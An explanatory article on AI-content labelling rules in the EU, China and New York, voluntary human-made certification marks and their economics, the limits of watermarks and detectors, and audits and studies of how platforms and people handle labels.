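Deployers must tell the audience about deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. If the deep fake is part of a clearly artistic, satirical or fictional work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

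Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output, but deployers had no grace period. People who make deep fakes for fun are exempt unless they regularly earn money from them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

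The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. The Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code states that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough, so images, sound and video need two. The first is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern in the content that software can detect but people can't perceive. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

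For deployers, the code is mostly about label design. Signatories promise labels or icons that people will notice under normal conditions (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

### Why a fantasy novel needs no label

The stated purpose of these rules is "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation" (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). That purpose explains which works need a label better than any concern for buyers' preferences about how a work was made. The table applies the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July.

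| AI-generated content | What the audience must be told |
|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | Nothing |
| Imaginary forests and castles in a video game | Nothing |
| A self-published book on climate change that nobody has reviewed | A clear label |
| The same book after an expert has checked it and a publisher has taken responsibility | Nothing |
| A song in the style of an existing artist | A disclosure that doesn't spoil the song |
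| A film with a digital replica of a dead actor | A disclosure that doesn't spoil the film |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's presenters discussing the news | A clear label |

Article 50 does not help a reader who buys a novel wanting contact with a human mind. General consumer law may still stop a publisher from falsely claiming that a person wrote the book, but the publisher does not have to say how it was written.

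The exception for reviewed text makes sense for readers who worry about errors, since a competent editor can catch them, but it doesn't help those who worry about journalists' jobs, because one editor might check the machine-written articles that replaced several reporters. The review has to be real, so a spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception also no longer applies if a machine substantially changes the text after the editor approves it.

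Translation receives even less attention. The guidelines list AI translation with grammar correction and spellchecking, as a minor alteration that needs no invisible mark, let alone a visible label. They require a mark when a system's rewrite changes a text's style, structure and meaning, which is a better test than counting words. But they give a reader who cares most about the English sentences of a translated novel no right to know that those sentences were machine-generated.

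Under the guidelines, content is authentic if its source or process of creation is what it purports to be, including the involvement of real people. A fully synthetic actor, or software that makes an actor look younger, is therefore likely to make a film scene a deep fake, even though the audience knows the story is invented. Viewers who care whether a person gave the performance will often get a disclosure. An AI-generated landscape behind a real actor does not require one, and the opening credits of *Secret Invasion* probably wouldn't either, because nobody would mistake such stylised images for a recording.

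The fantasy novel may still carry a watermark that its readers can't see. Providers must mark fiction along with everything else, and the code requires them to watermark any plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. But they may restrict the software that reads text watermarks to verified experts. If they do, ordinary readers could not check a book themselves, though a certifier perhaps could.

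### Rules in China and New York

China has required labels since 1 September 2025, under the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. Like the EU, it requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. But it also requires visible labels on text from services that imitate human writing, and the measures have no general exception for art or for text that an editor has reviewed. A machine-written story on a Chinese fiction site should therefore carry a label. A printed copy seems to fall outside the measures, which regulate internet services.

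Chinese platforms also have to look for AI content themselves. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it AI-generated. If only the uploader has declared it, the label must say that it may be AI-generated, and if the platform only detects traces of AI, the label must say that it is suspected to be. These three labels convey uncertainty better than a single one would. However, a provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The provider must keep records of this for at least six months, which may help investigators trace a missing label but doesn't help readers.

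New York's synthetic-performer law, in force since June 2026, is much narrower. Anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

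New York's law comes closer to protecting a process preference than most of Article 50 does. Suppose a shop advertises a real jumper on a synthetic model, and the picture shows its colour and fit accurately. The shop must disclose that no person modelled the jumper, even though the picture doesn't impersonate a celebrity. A shopper who objects to replacing models with software can act on that disclosure. But the law exempts audio advertisements. It also exempts trailers and other advertisements for films, television programmes and games if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself.

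### Marks for human work

Authors can use a voluntary "human-made" mark, which works like an organic label, to reach readers these laws leave out. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To use the mark, an author registers a book, declares that a person wrote the text and signs a licence. The public can look up registered books in a database. Authors may still use a spelling or grammar checker for minor help.

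The Guild's mark is checked much less strictly than organic food. The Guild relies mainly on the author's declaration, though it can withdraw the mark and sue anyone who misuses it. Organic inspectors can compare a farmer's sales with what her fields could produce. An output of 370 novels in about a year would surely raise suspicion, but there is no comparable limit on how many a person could plausibly write.

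A declaration costs an author almost nothing, which helps a novelist who expects to sell a few hundred copies. But a dishonest author can make one just as easily, and loses little unless someone exposes him. A certifier could ask for dated drafts, notes and an interview about the book, but an AI system can write false drafts too. Watching the author work would be more reliable but far more intrusive. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) warn in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that certification could become surveillance, and argue for keeping only the minimum record needed to support the claim.

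They also want the record to describe who did what, since most work will involve both people and machines. A certificate might name the person who wrote the text and the person who made the final judgement, and list the stages that a machine carried out. But some creators will dislike the exposure. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed two creators and four social media users before designing a system of detailed AI credits. One creator, an artist, regarded prompts as proprietary creative work. The other had used AI to extend magazine pictures without saying so, for fear that viewers would assume the entire post was AI-generated.

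Books by People, a British company, certifies publishers instead of single books, which can spread the cost. Its stamp is called "Organic Literature". A publisher whose editors work through drafts with authors already has much of the evidence that a person wrote the book. Self-published authors, who have no such editor, would need another way to prove it.

### When a mark stays honest

McGurk and Khachaturov set out the condition under which human makers buy a mark and cheats do not:

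cost of faking the mark > price premium > honest maker's cost of proof.

Honest makers won't use a mark if proving their claim costs more than the premium it earns. If the premium exceeds the cost of faking the mark, cheats will use it too, and buyers will no longer learn anything from it. The cost of faking includes the reputation and damages a cheat stands to lose, so it depends on how likely he is to be caught.

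Suppose readers pay $1.50 more for a novel with a human-made mark. An honest author spends $400 to prove she wrote hers, regardless of how many copies she sells. A cheat can fake the evidence for $100, but he has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost him $20,000. His expected cost is therefore $100 + 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,100.

| Copies sold | Total premium | Does the mark pay for an honest author? | Does it pay for a cheat? |
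|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $300 | No | No |
| 2,000 | $3,000 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | $30,000 | Yes | Yes |

The same mark separates human work from fakes only for books that sell between about 270 and 4,070 copies. It is too expensive for authors who sell fewer, and those who sell more have an incentive to fake it. A bestselling author probably has more reputation to lose than this example assumes, but someone who publishes under a new pen name each month has very little. If exposure cost that person only $2,000, even the certainty of being exposed would not stop them from faking a mark worth $3,000.

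One remedy is a penalty that grows with sales. If a seller caught cheating had to repay four times the premium he had earned, a 30 per cent chance of exposure would make the expected penalty 1.2 times the premium, enough to deter him at any level of sales. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be about twenty times the premium, and a certifier might struggle to collect that from someone who sells under a pen name.

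McGurk and Khachaturov expect the condition to become harder to meet. As machine-made work becomes more common, the premium for human work should rise, which makes cheating more attractive, and better imitation makes faking cheaper. In the example, if convincing false drafts cost $5 and the chance of exposure fell to 10 per cent, faking would cost only $2,005. A cheat would then use the mark on a novel that sold 2,000 copies, even if the premium had not changed.

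They also suggest that a human-made mark's meaning partly protects it, because a machine-made good cannot carry the mark without contradicting it. This gives little protection, because the contradiction makes a cheating seller's claim false but not expensive to make, and a buyer who can't tell that the good is machine-made will still pay the premium.

An honest mark also doesn't guarantee that human work will survive. The condition compares makers who have already done the work, but someone deciding whether to write a novel by hand must also expect to recover the extra cost, and $3,000 is low pay for a year's writing. In the example of the 100 buyers, a certificate costing 1 raised the price gap from 3 to 4, so deterring a seller from faking it required an expected loss of more than 4 per unit.

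The size of the premium is uncertain. Neither payment experiment with stories or games detected one. But McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions run by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas that gave people a financial reason to state their true valuations. People valued artworks less if they believed AI had been involved, and even slight involvement lowered valuations a lot. If many buyers feel this way, a mark that allows minor AI help may not give them what they think they are paying for, so the certifier needs to state its exceptions clearly.

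### What software can and cannot prove

Instead of taking authors at their word, a certifier could look for watermarks. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing the AI system's choice of words, so they survive copying, but heavy rewording can remove them. According to the European code, they are less reliable in short texts than in very long ones. The code requires providers to test their marks against paraphrasing and repeated translation, and to make them withstand such changes as far as is technically feasible.

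A watermark in a supposedly human-written novel would be fairly strong evidence that a machine produced some of it, though someone could have copied the mark onto human writing, which providers are supposed to test for under the code. The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the novel, because a cheat could have rewritten the text, used a model whose maker doesn't watermark its output, or perhaps switched off the watermark in a model run on his own computer.

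Content Credentials, which are signed records built on a widely used industry standard, can show which program made a file and how somebody edited it. But such records don't establish how much a person contributed, as McGurk and Khachaturov note. For example, a person could generate a chapter on one device, type it into a word processor on another and receive an accurate record of having typed it. The record can also get lost. LeeYouk notes that a screenshot separates an image from its metadata.

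Detection programs look for patterns typical of machine output, so they work on content that carries no mark. When cheats are rare, a larger share of the authors flagged are innocent. Suppose 1,000 authors apply for a human-made mark and 50 of them submit machine-written novels. A program that catches 90 per cent of the machine-written books and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones will flag about 45 cheats and 10 honest authors, so about one in six flagged authors is innocent. If a false accusation costs an author $20,000, a 1 per cent risk of one adds $200 to her expected cost of proof, raising it from $400 to $600 in the earlier example.

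Human judges are no substitute, since a meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, cited in LeeYouk, found that people did not spot fakes significantly better than chance. When a book is flagged, a certifier would do better to ask for drafts than to assume fraud. The Orélien affair suggests that even then the evidence may not settle the matter.

### An audit of four platforms

Social media gives a better idea of how labels work at scale, because many images and videos carry marks that platforms can read automatically. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They used 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten AI tools. On 21 September they uploaded each one to every platform that accepted it. After a day, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 per cent). Instagram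 labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

The researchers found no machine-readable signal in two of the files. Excluding those files raises the rate only slightly, to 34 of 52, so missing signals were not the main problem. TikTok says it uses the industry's metadata standard, but it missed both files from OpenAI, which carried that metadata. The platforms also removed most of the original signals from files that the researchers downloaded again, though OpenAI's and Google's tools could still detect their own signals. A downloaded video that someone reposts may therefore carry less evidence of its origin than the original.

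The researchers also collected 10,722 posts in late August and examined 500 closely. They judged 75 to be deep fakes under the Commission's definition. Of the 43 they found by searching for terms such as "war" and "flood", only 14 carried a platform's AI label. Deep fakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

If the 43 were a random sample, the true share with labels could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. The researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, but it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the figure, because some of what they missed was labelled. They saw no clear sign of AI in five posts that carried a platform's label. The sample also doesn't measure compliance with Article 50, because it included posts from as far back as August 2023, and deployers need not label content they generated before August 2026. Platforms' own responsibilities come mainly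 from the Digital Services Act, which lists labelling as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks but doesn't directly require it.

Labelling seems to have improved. An audit in June 2025 found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram. In the 2026 sample, 58 per cent of AI content across the four platforms had a platform label or another visible disclosure, though the two audits used different methods. Some labels are still easy to miss. On Instagram, only 60 per cent were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82 per cent on YouTube and all of them on TikTok and X.

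### What people infer from a missing label

When labelling is this patchy, a missing label is only weak evidence that a video is real. About 11 per cent of the posts from the "war" and "flood" searches were deep fakes. Excluding the 14 labelled posts lowers the share to about 8 per cent.

People seem to read too much into a missing label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States social media posts with images and asked whether the claims were true. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw AI images labelled, either all correctly or with some mistakes. Labels helped slightly with false claims illustrated by AI images, which participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one.

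But participants who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They kept relying on labels even when some were wrong.

The participants used information about how an image was made to judge whether a claim was true, but a real photograph of one flood can illustrate a lie about another, and an AI picture can illustrate an accurate story. This is a serious drawback for a law meant to reduce deception. It matters less to someone who only wants to avoid AI pictures, since she can use the label to do that if the platform has applied it wherever it should.

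Explaining how labels work may not stop people from trusting unlabeled content more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation (2026)* cites research in which putting warnings on disputed posts made posts without a warning more credible, even after participants had learned how the warnings worked. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. A label's effect on one item therefore depends on what people think about the items around it.

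A human-made mark has the same problem in reverse. Suppose people wrote 80 of every 100 novels and machines wrote 20. If only 4 of the 80 human authors apply for a mark, 76 of the 96 unmarked novels are still human work. That is 79 per cent, compared with 80 per cent of all novels, so a missing mark is almost no evidence of machine authorship. Readers who treated it as evidence would turn away from most human authors and push them to pay for a certificate to escape suspicion. By the unravelling argument, that suspicion would be justified only once nearly every human author who could prove their authorship had bought the mark.
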